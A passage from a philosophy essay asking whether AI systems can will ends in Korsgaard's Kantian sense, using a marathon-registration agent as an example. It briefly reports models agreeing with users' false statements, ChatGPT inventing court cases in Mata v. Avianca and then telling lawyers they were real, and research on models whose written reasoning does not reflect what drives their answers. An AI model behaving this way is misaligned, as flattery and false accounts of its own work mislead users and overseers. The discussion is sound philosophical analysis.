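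Chai and Railton agree that people set most of the goals of current AI systems, as a passenger does when she tells a driverless taxi where to go. The system itself forms only subgoals and plans. But they deny that all agents have to work this way. Animals and people change their final goals as well as their plans, and they think this happens for a good reason, since an agent with fixed responses adapts poorly when circumstances change.

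This seems a better approach to the question of where goals come from. Ana's father might have talked her into running, and somebody else wrote the rota she works to as a nurse, but these ends are still hers because she took them up and could have declined them. The question for a machine is whether it can take up or decline a goal, and finding out who typed the goal in doesn't settle that. Manna and Nath would answer that a program determines what the machine does. But Korsgaard accepts that something other than our own reasoning might determine our thoughts, and holds that we still have to decide as if we were free. If she is right, a Kantian needs to show that the machine doesn't deliberate as if it were free, not just that its behaviour has causes.

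Chai and Railton don't thereby show that machines are agents in the sense the hopeful argument requires. We may call a robotic vacuum cleaner faulty when it leaves a corner dirty, but we don't call it incoherent. Chai and Railton list self-reflection and self-regulation in the light of norms among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents. A notion of agency broad enough to cover existing machines is therefore too thin to support Kantian limits on ends, and it is doubtful whether any machine is an agent in a sense rich enough to support them. Ferrero's reply to Enoch had a similar weakness, because it defended only the general concept of agency and not Korsgaard's conception of it.

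Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, recommend designing machines that fit the richer notion by reasoning about which ends to have. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had proposed a machine that tries to find out what people want. Because it remains uncertain, it has an incentive to ask them, and to let them switch it off. Wright and Sparks think this improves on giving a machine fixed goals, but point out that what people want is not always good. They want machines to respond to reasons for and against an end, and deny that a machine which takes efficient means to pointless ends is really intelligent.

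Bostrom could accept Wright and Sparks's use of the word "intelligent" and still ask what machines that don't qualify would do. Their proposal also fits his view better than it fits the hopeful argument, since designers need to build in a concern for good ends only if capability doesn't bring it automatically. Wright and Sparks don't expect such machines to be autonomous in Kant's sense, and think machines may never be capable of the freedom this requires.

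### What behaviour can show

Watching what a machine does may not settle whether it is an agent. Researchers have studied whether language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, keep to an assigned goal or drift away from it, and whether they take the means they themselves identify. Both questions seem similar to questions about Ana.

Suppose the organisers of her marathon tell such an agent to fill 5,000 places by the end of March. For the first week it answers enquiries and contacts running clubs. By the third week it spends most of its time trying to sell T-shirts. It might have given up its goal, or lost it the way Ana lost hers when she hit her head. It might still have the goal and be neglecting it. Or it might never have had a goal, and have only been continuing a long text in which running clubs came up often at first and T-shirts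 later. Only neglecting a goal it still has would violate the instrumental principle, and counting T-shirt emails can't show which of the four happened.

Suppose instead that the agent writes that it can fill the places only by contacting the waiting list, and then does not contact it. The agent looks just like Ana in November, but it is incoherent only if filling the places is its end and it believes what it wrote. Sarma cites research by Miles Turpin and colleagues on language models that produce plausible step-by-step reasoning for answers that depend on something else, such as how the question is framed. If a written plan doesn't control what the agent does, the plan and the inaction may just be two outputs that don't match. This doesn't show that the agent has no ends, since people also invent reasons for what they do, but it makes the agent's own account of its ends weaker evidence.

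Steady pursuit of a goal doesn't settle whether an agent has committed itself to that goal either. An agent that filled all 5,000 places despite every distraction would pass Armstrong's test of reaching similar outcomes from different starting positions. But a thermostat that brings a room to 19 degrees however cold it was in the morning would pass too, and hardly anyone thinks a thermostat has committed itself to a goal.

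Sarma holds that observation can show that a system lacks norm-responsiveness but can never show that it has it. The evidence of its absence includes models that agree with users' false statements, and *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. When they had asked it to verify the cases, it told them the cases were real. People also flatter and bluff, but Sarma says that a person who does so violates a norm that she was capable of following, whereas the model lacks the capacity. If the same behaviour can be a violation in a person and a sign of incapacity in a model, then the behaviour does not distinguish them. Sarma therefore has to rely on the argument about optimisation, which fails to separate how a model was trained from how it works.

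Our evidence about Ana included the wedding invitation she turned down, as well as what she said about the marathon and whether she trained. We could look for similar evidence in the organisers' agent. It might hold back part of its budget for a final round of advertising, or notice without prompting that T-shirts had distracted it and go back to the clubs. An apology would be weaker evidence, because the model learned to write from people who apologise. A stable internal state that guides the system's planning across many tasks would also be evidence, especially if altering that state altered the plans.

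Such findings would make it much more reasonable to say that the agent has a goal. Whether they would also show that it *wills* an end depends on what willing is. Dung takes goals to be a way of describing certain patterns in behaviour, so for him there may be nothing to find beyond those patterns. For Korsgaard, willing an end is a first-personal act by which an agent binds itself, and a machine could show all the same patterns without performing that act.
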